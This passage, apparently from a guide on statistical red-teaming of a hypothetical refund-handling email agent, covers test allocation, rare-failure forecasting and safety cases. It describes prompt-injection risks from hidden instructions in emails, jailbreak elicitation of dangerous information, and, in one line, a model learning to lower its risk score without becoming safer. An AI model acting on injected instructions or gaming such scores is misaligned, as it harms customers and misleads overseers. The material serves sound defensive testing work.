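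Tests written from scratch have no inclusion probability either, because they weren't sampled from real use. The company therefore can't weight its 99 attack emails for risk A (refunds from hidden instructions), and nobody can convert the rates CART found with its own rewritten tests into prevalence.

### Measuring the rate or finding failures

The company's split is good for finding failures and bad for measuring the overall rate. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the routine emails, which make up 95% of the log but got only a fifth of the tests. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out which split makes the weighted estimate most precise. It gives each group tests in proportion to

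*Nₕ*√(*pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*))

where *Nₕ* is the group's size and *pₕ* its failure rate. The square root measures how much results vary within the group. If the failure rates are 1% for routine emails and 10% for flagged ones, these products are about 945 and 150, so routine emails should get about 431 of the 500 tests.

| Plan | Routine | Flagged | Standard error (percentage points) | Failures found, on average |
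|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted split | 100 | 400 | 0.94 | 41 |
| Random sample of the whole log | about 475 | about 25 | 0.52 | 7 |
| Neyman's split | 431 | 69 | 0.48 | 11 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. With the targeted split, the company would need nearly four times as many tests to match the precision of Neyman's split. A random sample is almost as precise as Neyman's split and doesn't require guessing the failure rates first. A company that only wants to know the overall rate therefore loses little precision by ignoring its filter.

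The best split also depends on what the company wants to estimate. If it wanted to estimate total harm, and a failure on a flagged email did ten times as much harm as one on a routine email, Neyman's rule would give flagged emails about 307 of the 500 tests.

### Active testing

Some results take much more work to score than to produce. The company could let a copy of the agent answer all 10,000 emails overnight, but a lawyer might have to decide whether each statement about customers' rights (risk C) is true. In active testing, the evaluator uses predictions to choose which results to score. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version that most later work builds on.

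They warn that picking the cases a model is least sure about will probably overestimate its error rate, because such cases tend to be harder than average. They therefore draw cases at random, one at a time, with unequal chances, and weight each result. If *q* is the chance of picking a case at step *m*, its weight is

*v* = 1 + ((*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1)

where *N* is the number of cases in the pool and *M* the number the evaluator can afford to score. If all the remaining cases are equally likely to be picked, the weight is 1. A case with half that chance gets a weight of nearly 2, as long as *M* is small compared with *N*. The chances can depend on earlier results, so adaptive tests can also yield an unbiased estimate if the program draws from a fixed pool, gives every remaining case some chance and records *q*.

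The ideal rule picks each case in proportion to its loss, the size of the model's error on it. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues predict them with a second model, called a surrogate. But for pass-or-fail scores, this rule is no more precise than random sampling unless the surrogate can identify cases that are certain to pass. In the company's log, it would pick each flagged email ten times as often as each routine one, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from a random sample. Neyman's split, which picks each flagged email only about three times as often, is slightly more precise.

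Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. The surrogate could be a tenth of the size of the model under test, and it could help choose good test cases without the larger model first being run on every case. They tested the method on four text-classification tasks, mostly with Meta's Llama 2 models, and scored each case by the probability the model gave to the right answer. The estimates' squared error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, about the same gain as scoring 47% more random cases.

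In one case, active testing did worse than random sampling because of wrong labels. Of the 45 sentences where the tested model gave the labelled answer the lowest probability, 75% were mislabelled. A good surrogate probably expected the model to do well on these sentences and so gave them little chance of selection. When one was selected, its large apparent error got a large weight. An evaluator who relies on weighted results should therefore recheck the scoring of any failure with a high weight. In the company's log, this is the single routine failure that accounts for 95 of the estimated 145.

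Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that weighting cases individually did not beat random sampling when models write out their answers. They blame cases that the surrogate finds easy and the tested model finds hard, which get a low chance of selection and then a huge weight. Their solution is to weight whole groups instead:

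1. A small surrogate answers each question ten times.
2. The evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of the ten answers varies.
3. An approximation of Neyman's rule divides the tests among the groups, using the surrogate's consistency in place of the unknown failure rates.
4. The evaluator draws questions at random within each group and weights the results.

On four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer scored answers (22.9% on average) than random sampling to reach the same precision. For GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 scored answers gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones. The method adds a constant of 0.75 to the surrogate's estimate of variation, which can't exceed 0.5, so the surrogate only moderately changes how intensively each group is tested.

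These savings are useful when experts do the scoring, but they are small compared with the effect of replacing the company's targeted split with a random sample, which would reduce the squared error of the estimated overall rate by about 70%. The benchmarks are also weak evidence about rare failures, because their answers could be checked by a program and errors were fairly common.

### What zero failures shows

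If the agent passes every test, the estimated failure rate is zero, which is rarely believable. A better summary is the highest rate that the results leave plausible. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of *n* passes in a row, equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of n tests fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is often called the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, this bound is about 0.3%, compared with 5.5% under the stopping rule that lets the evaluator check the results after every test. The rule of three gives a tighter bound partly because it applies only when no test fails and the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance.

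For risk D (destructive database changes), 621 clean tests give a bound of about 0.48%. The flaw in the invented example appears in only 0.1% of tests, so 621 tests could easily miss it. The company would need about 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to 0.1%.

The bound applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose the 621 tests were a random sample of customers' requests to cancel several orders at once, and one email in 1,000 contains such a request. The company could say that fewer than about five emails in a million would cause a destructive change in this way. If the company's own testers wrote the 621 requests, a safety case could not treat the results as a bound on the failure rate in real use.

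Zero failures in one group can also make a weighted estimate look much more precise than it is. If the agent fails on 1% of routine emails, 100 routine tests have a 37% chance of showing no failures. The company would then estimate an overall rate of 0.5%, and the usual formula would give a standard error of just 0.03 percentage points. But applying the rule of three to the routine emails shows that the overall rate could be as high as about 3.3%.

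### Failures of kinds not yet seen

The rule of three treats every pass alike, but the kinds of behaviour seen in passing tests also help to estimate how much behaviour remains unseen. Böhme's estimate, which comes from ecology, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests to give the chance that the next test reveals a new kind. It also works for kinds of failure. Suppose the company's 40 failures on 400 flagged emails fall into eight kinds, four of which occurred once and two twice. The next flagged email then has about a 1% chance (4/400) of revealing a new kind of failure.

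A related formula estimates how many kinds remain undiscovered. If *f*₁ kinds occurred once and *f*₂ occurred twice, the estimate is *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), or four in this example. Finding many kinds only once suggests that the tests narrowly missed many others.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) tried both formulas on a week-long run of AFL, a popular fuzzer, against a widely used image-reading library. AFL found no crashes, so the useful quantity to estimate was how many paths through the program it had yet to find.

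| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 78% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 98% |

After 24 hours, AFL was finding a new path about every 15 minutes, and Böhme suggests this would be a reasonable time to stop. The formula implied that about 110 paths remained. By the end of the week, however, AFL had found about 300 more, so by the end of the first day it had found at most about 95% of the paths. These figures cover only the paths that AFL could in principle reach from its starting inputs.

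The fuzzer's method may explain part of the shortfall. Both formulas assume that the chance of each kind of behaviour stays constant, but AFL keeps inputs that reached new code and tries variations of them, so its chance of finding a particular error rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and finds that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the true risk. An engineer who trusted such an estimate might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

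The same problem affects automated red teaming. A program that rewrites its most successful attacks gets better at attacking, so a failure rate estimated from its early rounds will be too low for later rounds and for a fraudster who learns in the same way.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an error in the opposite direction. In their example, the 100th test of a program is the first to enter a long, unexplored branch. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the old formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Their method instead counts the tests that contain at least one such block. Three tests do, which gives 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of the old formula's. A tester who used their method to decide when to stop would waste about a seventh as much time as one who used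 the old formula.

Agent testing needs the same precaution, because one muddled conversation can produce an unusual tool call, error message and reply. An evaluator should count these as one surprising episode. Lee and Böhme also tried their method on adaptive fuzzing, where its errors were up to ten times smaller than the old formula's, but their theory assumes that the chances do not change during testing.

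### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A bound of 3/*n* is of little use to a developer whose model will answer millions of times as many queries as anyone can test. One way to estimate rarer failures is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies it to language models. A model that refuses a harmful request usually has a small chance of complying if someone asks again. The paper calls the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Even when the model passes every test, the highest of these probabilities show how close it came to failing.

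Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out what share of the test queries score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in *n* to forecast the highest elicitation probability among *n* future queries.

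Suppose that one in 100 of the invented company's emails with hidden instructions has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% (10⁻⁴), and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1% (10⁻³). A straight line on this scale means each tenfold increase in the number of emails shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, which here is a quarter (from 4 to 3). The forecast is therefore about 0.6% (10⁻²·²⁵) for the worst of 10,000 emails and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

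Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their untuned versions, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

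The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. Many of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was below 0.02. But a developer who expects billions of queries also cares about tiny probabilities.

The forecasts can also help divide a budget. Jones and colleagues considered a hypothetical red team choosing between an expensive model for generating attacks and a cheaper one that produced 10 to 100 times as many for the same money. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the options' results differed more than 100-fold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

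Measuring elicitation probabilities can take many model runs. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured only the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller check, they sampled at least 100 responses to each query and looked for a key word. At 100 runs per email, the invented company's whole budget would cover only ten emails. The company could use the method only if its model's supplier reported the probability of each output, and only for a failure with a fixed form, such as a particular call to the refund tool.

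### When the riskiest kind of query is missing

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind these forecasts: that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, and that the test set contains the kinds of query that will produce the worst failures. The second assumption can fail even if the test queries and real queries come from the same source. If one query in a hundred million triggers a failure, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real queries will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the common queries, and the forecast may be far too low.

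They tested the forecast on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. That is a much smaller extrapolation than Jones and colleagues attempted, so the kinds of query in the test set seem to matter at least as much as the size of the extrapolation.

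Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line used in the forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new cases by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst risks. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this approach. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, and suggest checking it with measurements not used in training.

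### Sampling failures more often and reweighting

An evaluator can also make rare failures common during testing and then correct the estimate for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model's responses to a given query. The paper first shows that testing one response per request can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful responses. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

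Their method is a form of importance sampling:

1. Make a less safe copy of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse.
2. Sample responses from this copy, and have another model judge which are harmful.
3. Weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it, divided by how likely the copy was.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of responses.

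For example, suppose the copy gives a harmful response half the time, and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each of these responses. The original's failure rate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The weight, here 1/5,000, plays the same role as one over the inclusion probability in the company's email log.

The copy has to be unsafe enough to fail often but similar enough to the original to fail in the same ways. Angell and colleagues therefore choose the strength of the change automatically, using a tenth of the queries. They may also let the copy write only the first part of a response before the original takes over.

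For five models, the method's estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, with the largest reduction for the rarest failures. It could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one such failure.

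The comparison left out queries for which 10,000 direct samples showed no failure, so it did not directly check the method's much smaller estimates, some as low as five in a trillion. If the original model fails in a way that the copy rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model does not have. The experiments covered single replies from fairly small models that did not use tools or reason at length before answering. Errors by the judge carry over into the estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. This would hardly matter for a refund agent connected to a copy of the database, but it would matter for a model that could cause damage outside its test environment.

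### From one query to future use

An evaluator who tests only one wording of each attack could miss most of the risk, even if the estimate for that wording is accurate. Angell and colleagues used a separate model to reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective, and the chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one model, rewording a request raised the chance from about one in a million to 19%.

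To forecast the risk from unseen queries, they used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But if they split the individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, so nearly all the "unseen" queries were rewordings of requests already tested.

Both methods for rare failures thus assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, although the importance-sampling estimate for a single fixed query does not need this assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that if the deployment is large enough, a difference between the two sources that is tiny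 by common statistical measures can cause an arbitrarily large error in the forecast.

Reweighting old test results can easily correct for some changes in use. If flagged emails rose from 5% to 20% of the invented company's mail and the failure rate in each group stayed the same, reweighting would raise the estimated overall failure rate from 1.45% to 2.8%. But if fraudsters began to share a trick that worked, the failure rate among flagged emails would rise, and reweighting old results would not detect the increase.

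Regularly testing a new random reserve of 100 recent emails would catch some of these changes. If the overall failure rate had risen to 5%, the reserve would contain four or more failures about 74% of the time, compared with about 6% if the rate were still 1.45%.

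## Comparing the four guides and combining them in one plan

A reserve of randomly chosen tests shows how the hypothetical agent handles ordinary emails, but most of the company's tests should go where failures are likely or serious. The four guides lead to different choices about where to test because they are based on different evidence.

| Guide | What it needs | Main cost | Failures it favours | Failures it tends to miss |
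|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | People who know the system and its likely attackers | Expert time, from an afternoon for a checklist to months for a quantified model | Severe harms that someone can imagine | Harms and users that nobody on the team thought of |
| Static analysis | Access to code, settings and permissions | Little computing, but staff time to sort out false alarms | Dangerous actions that the model or an outsider's text can trigger | Failures that leave no trace in the code, such as false replies |
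| Incident data | Logs, complaints or public reports | Staff time to read and classify them | Frequent harms that people notice and report | Rare, silent or new failures |
| Adaptive testing | A working test environment and reliable scoring | Test episodes and extra model calls | Failures that appear often in tests | Rare failures, however severe |

Threat modelling would lead the company to A (refunds from hidden instructions), B (leaks of another customer's data) and D (destructive database changes), since each threatens an obvious asset. It could easily miss C (false statements about customers' rights). Static analysis can trace paths for A, B and D but does not help with C.

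Complaints and logs are likely to show C, because customers dispute what the agent told them. They will seldom show B, since people rarely learn that a stranger saw their data, and they will show D only after it has done damage. Adaptive testing shifts toward C, where the agent fails one test in ten, unless the company weights results by harm. No guide covers E (failures in other languages) if all the targeted tests are in English.

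### Studies that compare or combine guides

No published study appears to have applied all four guides to the same AI deployment at equal cost. Several studies compare parts of the guides, but they use different systems and measures, so comparing their figures would not give a reliable ranking.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from ten agent benchmarks, using published results for 12 to 101 agents on each. On a benchmark of 500 software repairs, 100 random tasks revealed about 27 failures. The 100 tasks that a language model had rated hardest in advance revealed 53. But estimates of the agents' success rate based on those tasks were off by about 26 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the random ones.

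Taking tasks from each category in turn gave the most accurate estimates on that benchmark, with an error of 1.8 points. This method had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on programming contests its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling. Asgari and colleagues also tried using past results, choosing tasks that about half of the other agents had failed, but this found fewer failures than random sampling on eight benchmarks. That is only a weak test of incident data because the method was designed for ranking agents.

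The study is good evidence that one set of tests rarely serves both purposes, which supports keeping a separate random reserve. It provides little evidence about rare harms, because the typical agent failed 27% to 77% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury came closest to testing a combination of guides, because their impact scores and task features partly serve as a threat model. With 50 trials, adding impact scores to observed failure rates clearly helped. The full combination used only 2.8% of its trials on tasks that never failed, compared with 34.2% under an equal split. Giving those tasks so few trials could be dangerous for a risk like D, because no task had more than 17 recorded trials, far too few to reveal a flaw that shows in one test in 1,000.

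Adaptive choice does not always help. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared an adaptive rule with uniform sampling for finding rewordings that made a model answer wrongly. Both used the same number of queries, and the paper found no evidence that the adaptive rule was better.

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) applied four techniques to ordinary software, a medical-records system with almost four million lines of code.

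| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Categories covered, of ten | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual tests written from a security standard | 37 | 32 | 9 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 7 | 2.22 |
| Automated tests of the running system | 23 | 17 | 7 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 7 | 1.17 |

Static analysis found the most flaws, 823, and the other techniques found only one of these. Exploratory testers, who choose each step based on what they have just seen, found the most severe flaws. The tests written from a standard, which resemble tests written from a threat model, covered the most categories. Only the rates of flaws found per hour, which come from student teams, compare the techniques over equal time. If each technique's share of severe flaws also applies to those rates, exploratory testing found severe flaws about ten times as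 fast as static analysis.

Other researchers have measured what each part adds to a combination. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that writes inputs to trigger flaws in ordinary software. Static analysis alone raised its output by 133% with one model and 58% with another. Adding feedback from running the software brought the total to about three times the unguided level with both models. *ACaM* (2026) reports that static analysis and a language model together identified the capabilities of 24 AI agents better than either did alone.

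### A combined plan for 1,000 tests

The company can use each guide for the part of the plan it suits best. The threat model provides the list of risks and *H*, the harm from missing each flaw. Static analysis shows which paths to test, incident data helps revise *q* (the probability of a flaw), and an adaptive rule chooses among the tests for a given risk. Zhang and colleagues built CART in a similar way, and it also returns to stored benchmark cases on a fixed schedule.

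Using the original guesses for *q*, *p* and *H*, the company could divide its 1,000 tests in three steps:

1. Set aside 150 for emails drawn at random from real use.
2. Give each of the four listed risks a minimum of 50, which uses 200.
3. Give the other 650, one at a time, to whichever risk has the most valuable next test.

| Use of tests | Best plan | Combined plan | Harm averted, best plan ($000) | Harm averted, combined plan ($000) |
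|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refunds from hidden instructions | 99 | 92 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| B: data leaks | 262 | 233 | 146.2 | 137.8 |
| C: false statements about rights | 18 | 50 | 15.3 | 17.9 |
| D: destructive database changes | 621 | 475 | 231.4 | 189.1 |
| Random reserve | 0 | 150 | – | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 479 | 429 |

After these tests, one more test would be worth about $311 on A, B or D but only $9 on C. The combined plan averts about $50,000 less harm from the listed risks than the best plan. The reserve accounts for about $43,000 of the difference and the minimum for about $7,000.

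In return, the company has a chance of finding E. Suppose that 8% of emails are in languages other than English and that the agent fails on 30% of them. Each random email then has a 2.4% chance of revealing the problem, and the chance that at least one of the 150 does so is

1 − 0.976¹⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

The reserve and the minimum together therefore pay for themselves if E's expected harm, *qH*, exceeds just under $52,000, which is the $50,000 cost divided by that chance. The calculation assumes that:

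- the company draws emails at random from all its mail, and they fail independently
- someone recognises each failure in the reserve
- the company then repairs the problem completely
- all tests cost the same, and the guesses for A to D are right
- the reserve finds nothing useful about A to D

The result depends heavily on how common E is. In the earlier pilot example, only 2% of emails were in other languages, and about 1% of those failed. At those rates, 150 random emails would have only a 3% chance of revealing a failure, and E's expected harm would have to exceed about $1.7 million. The reserve would still have a 95% chance of containing at least one email in another language. An evaluator who noticed it could add a targeted test, even if the agent had answered it correctly.

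### Recognising a failure

A scorer who reads only English may pass a wrong answer in Polish. If the company recognised half of the failures in its reserve, the chance of finding E would fall from 97% to 84%, and the break-even harm would rise to about $60,000. If it recognised none, the reserve would not help it find E.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* shows that this is a real concern. Government institutes and their partners tested two models as agents in nine languages, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and their verdicts differed from those of human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time. For most languages, the model judges were more lenient than the humans. The company should therefore ask someone who reads the language to check at least a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

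The same exercise gives some reason to doubt that E is large. Safeguards were only marginally stronger in English than in other languages overall, and in some cases they were weaker. The dataset was small and the agents had few safeguards, so the company would need to test its own agent to settle the question.

### How large a reserve should be

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long combined random and targeted tax audits. Each year, it has audited about 15,000 randomly selected returns, in addition to those it selects for likely underpayment. It uses the random audits to estimate unpaid tax, improve its targeting and identify new kinds of non-compliance.

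In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) simulated different mixtures of targeted and random selection with IRS audit records from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but the resulting estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4%. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random reduced that error to 6.1% and still recovered $41.3 million, a difference in revenue within the margin of error. Choosing all of them at random recovered only $12.7 million.

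These results support a small reserve, but tax errors are much more common than the failures the company is looking for. Almost half of the random audits changed the tax due by at least $200. With a tenth of its budget, the company would usually find far fewer failures.

The next table keeps the minimum of 50 tests per listed risk and varies the size of the reserve.

| Random emails | Harm averted on A to D ($000) | Chance of finding E | Chance of finding an unlisted failure in one email in 200 |
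|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 473 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 459 | 70% | 22% |
| 100 | 445 | 91% | 39% |
| 150 | 429 | 97% | 53% |
| 300 | 380 | 99.9% | 78% |

The first 50 emails in the reserve cost about $14,000 in harm not averted and give a 70% chance of finding E. Going from 100 to 150 emails costs slightly more than that and raises the chance by only six percentage points. If E were the only unlisted problem and its expected harm were $100,000, the best reserve would be about 85 emails. A reserve of 150 would be best only if E's expected harm were about $500,000, or if the company also wanted to catch rarer problems. Because the unlisted problems are unknown, the company has to choose the size partly by judging how much its threat model has missed.

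Any reserve that fits the budget would probably miss D. If one email in 1,000 asks the agent to cancel several orders, and the flaw shows in one such request in 1,000, a random email has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it. For 150 emails, the chance is about 0.015%. The company needs its 475 targeted tests to look for D.

### What an independent team adds

Some problems escape a team however many tests it runs, because every test reflects the same habits. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out when a second method helps. If *a* and *b* are the chances that two methods miss a given flaw, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen flaw is

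E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

where E is the average over flaws. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the methods tend to miss the same flaws and negative if each does well where the other does badly.

For example, suppose a team has a 10% chance of missing each flaw in one half of all flaws and a 90% chance of missing each flaw in the other half, so it misses 50% on average. If it repeats its work from scratch, it will miss 41% of flaws both times, rather than the 25% expected if the two attempts were independent. If a team with the opposite strengths does the second round, both teams will miss only 9%. A second team that also writes only English tests would still miss E every time.

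Outsiders are therefore most useful when they work differently. Kennedy and colleagues mention the criticism that in-house red teams are not blinded enough. The company could ask outsiders to list the risks themselves before seeing A to D, then compare the two lists. It could also recruit widely and keep the most effective testers. The organisers of one US exercise did this when they chose a second-round team from the 30 highest scorers in an open contest.

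### Worst harms or guaranteed coverage

One argument for concentrating on the worst harms is that D accounts for $500,000 of the $818,000 expected loss. The combined plan lowers the chance of catching D's flaw, if it exists, from 46% to 38%. Part of that reduction comes from giving C 32 extra tests, which avert only about $2,600. A company that would go bankrupt from a $10 million loss has reason to give D even more weight than D's expected loss suggests. Sinha and colleagues likewise advise red teams to estimate each asset's value and likelihood of exploitation before they begin.

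The argument for guaranteed coverage is that such estimates are often wrong. The table shows the harm actually averted on A to D when the true *q* for D is 0.05 but the company guesses a different value. In the last column, D's minimum is 250 tests instead of 50.

| Guess for D's *q* | No reserve or minimums ($000) | Combined plan ($000) | Combined plan, 250 tests minimum for D ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|
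| 0.05 (correct) | 479 | 429 | 429 |
| 0.5 (too high) | 323 | 378 | 378 |
| 0.005 (too low) | 376 | 328 | 397 |

If the guess is too high, the minimums stop D from taking nearly every test, and the combined plan does better even with part of the budget held in reserve. If the guess is too low, a minimum of 50 barely helps D, because its flaw is so hard to find. Raising D's minimum to 250 fixes this and changes nothing in the other two cases, where D already gets more than that.

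So equal minimums are a poor way to insure against missed flaws. A company should set a higher minimum where a missed flaw would be ruinous and hard to detect, and could reasonably give C no more than the 18 tests in the best plan. Minimums can't cover a risk that is missing from the list, so the company still needs the reserve. Even Sinha and colleagues, who want red teams to set priorities as attackers do, recommend randomised testing and methods for finding rare failures.

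### When to revise the split

The company should run the reserve first, while it can still move the other tests. If E is as common as assumed, the first failure will appear after about 42 random emails on average. The company could then add E to its list and take 50 tests from D to investigate it, which would reduce the harm averted on D by about $16,000.

A failure on a listed risk also changes the plan. Once a test reveals flaw A, the company no longer needs tests to find it, but it has to check the repair. If the flaw shows in 2% of tests, the company would need about 149 tests for a 95% chance of catching a failed repair, more than the 92 that A has in total. Repeating the email that exposed the flaw may take far fewer tests. A run of clean results is not by itself a reason to change the split, because the formula already assumes that earlier tests found nothing.

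New evidence about *q*, *p* or *H* does justify a change. It could come from a new model, a new tool, a report about a similar agent or a shift in what customers ask. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that red teaming will always lag behind attacks that emerge in use, because testers test only occasionally and use threat models fixed at the design stage. It recommends continuous monitoring alongside red teaming. The invented company could do a simple version of this by checking 50 random live emails a week. If a problem as common as E appeared after launch, four weeks of these checks would have about a 99% chance of including at least one failure.

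## How uneven testing leaves gaps in a safety case

To justify the launch, the hypothetical company has to argue that the agent is safe in everything it will do for customers. But it has tested only part of that work, which it chose because failures there seemed likely or serious.

### A safety case for the invented agent

Many AI safety cases use a structure called claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement, evidence as established facts such as test results, and an argument as the rule that connects the two.

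Suppose the company ran the best plan for its 1,000 tests, with no random reserve, and the agent passed every one. Its safety case might then have these parts:

- Top claim: for three months, the agent can answer customers' emails without unacceptable losses.
- Claims for each risk: the agent is unlikely to issue refunds because of hidden instructions (A), leak another customer's data (B), make false statements about rights (C) or damage the database (D).
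- Evidence: 99 clean tests for A, 262 for B, 18 for C and 621 for D.
- Assumptions: the model, tools and permissions stay the same, customers keep sending similar emails, and the scorers recognised every failure.

The test allocation appears only in the evidence, but the argument also depends on A to D being the only serious risks, and on the tests for each risk having covered the ways it could arise in real use. Companies often leave these two claims unstated.

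Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call such a connecting claim a warrant and want developers to write it down. In their example, a developer claims it can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three claims about how long each stage takes support this only if no time passes between the stages. Writing that condition down lets a reviewer question it.

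The assumptions need similar care. The company rents its model, and Lee and colleagues note that suppliers may update such models outside the customer's control. After an update, the company would have evidence about a model it no longer uses.

### What clean results are worth

The earlier figure of about 2.7% for the chance of flaw D after 621 clean tests comes from Bayes' rule. The starting chance is 5%, and the tests would all miss an existing flaw about 53.7% of the time, which gives

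(0.05 × 0.537) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.537) ≈ 2.7%

If the company had underestimated D's *q* and run just 148 tests, clean results would lower the true chance only from 5% to about 4.3%. A manager who reads "no failures found" beside D cannot tell these two situations apart.

The calculation also assumes that the warrant about coverage holds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests could never have revealed the flaw, perhaps because nobody wrote the kind of muddled request that triggers it. After 621 clean tests, the chance of the flaw would then be 3.2%, and no number of further tests of the same kind could bring it below about 1%. If the tests were certain to be capable of revealing the flaw, about 1,650 clean tests would reduce the chance to 1%. After enough clean tests, the company therefore gains more from checking what its tests cover than from running more of them.

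The same calculation for all four risks shows how misleading it would be to put an identical tick beside each.

| Risk | Clean tests | Chance of flaw before tests | Chance of flaw after tests | Expected loss after tests ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refunds from hidden instructions | 99 | 50% | 12% | 24 |
| B: data leaks | 262 | 20% | 6.3% | 63 |
| C: false statements about rights | 18 | 90% | 57% | 11 |
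| D: destructive database changes | 621 | 5% | 2.7% | 275 |

If the flaws are independent, there is still about a 66% chance that the agent has at least one of them after 1,000 tests without a failure. Most of that chance comes from C, where there is little evidence but the harm is small. D has by far the most tests but accounts for about three quarters of the remaining expected loss. The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to how well the company has supported a claim.

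### From a biased plan to a false claim

A hazard that nobody listed is the hardest gap to see, because nothing in the document marks it as missing. Risk E, failures in other languages, has no claim or evidence in this safety case, yet the top claim covers all customers. Gaikwad's experiment with translated requests suggests that this kind of omission is realistic.

A company can also mistake an untested area for a safe one. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes failures that occur while every measurement in use looks normal. In one example, which is close to risk C, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a tribunal found the airline liable. Nothing in the system compared the chatbot's statements with the actual policy.

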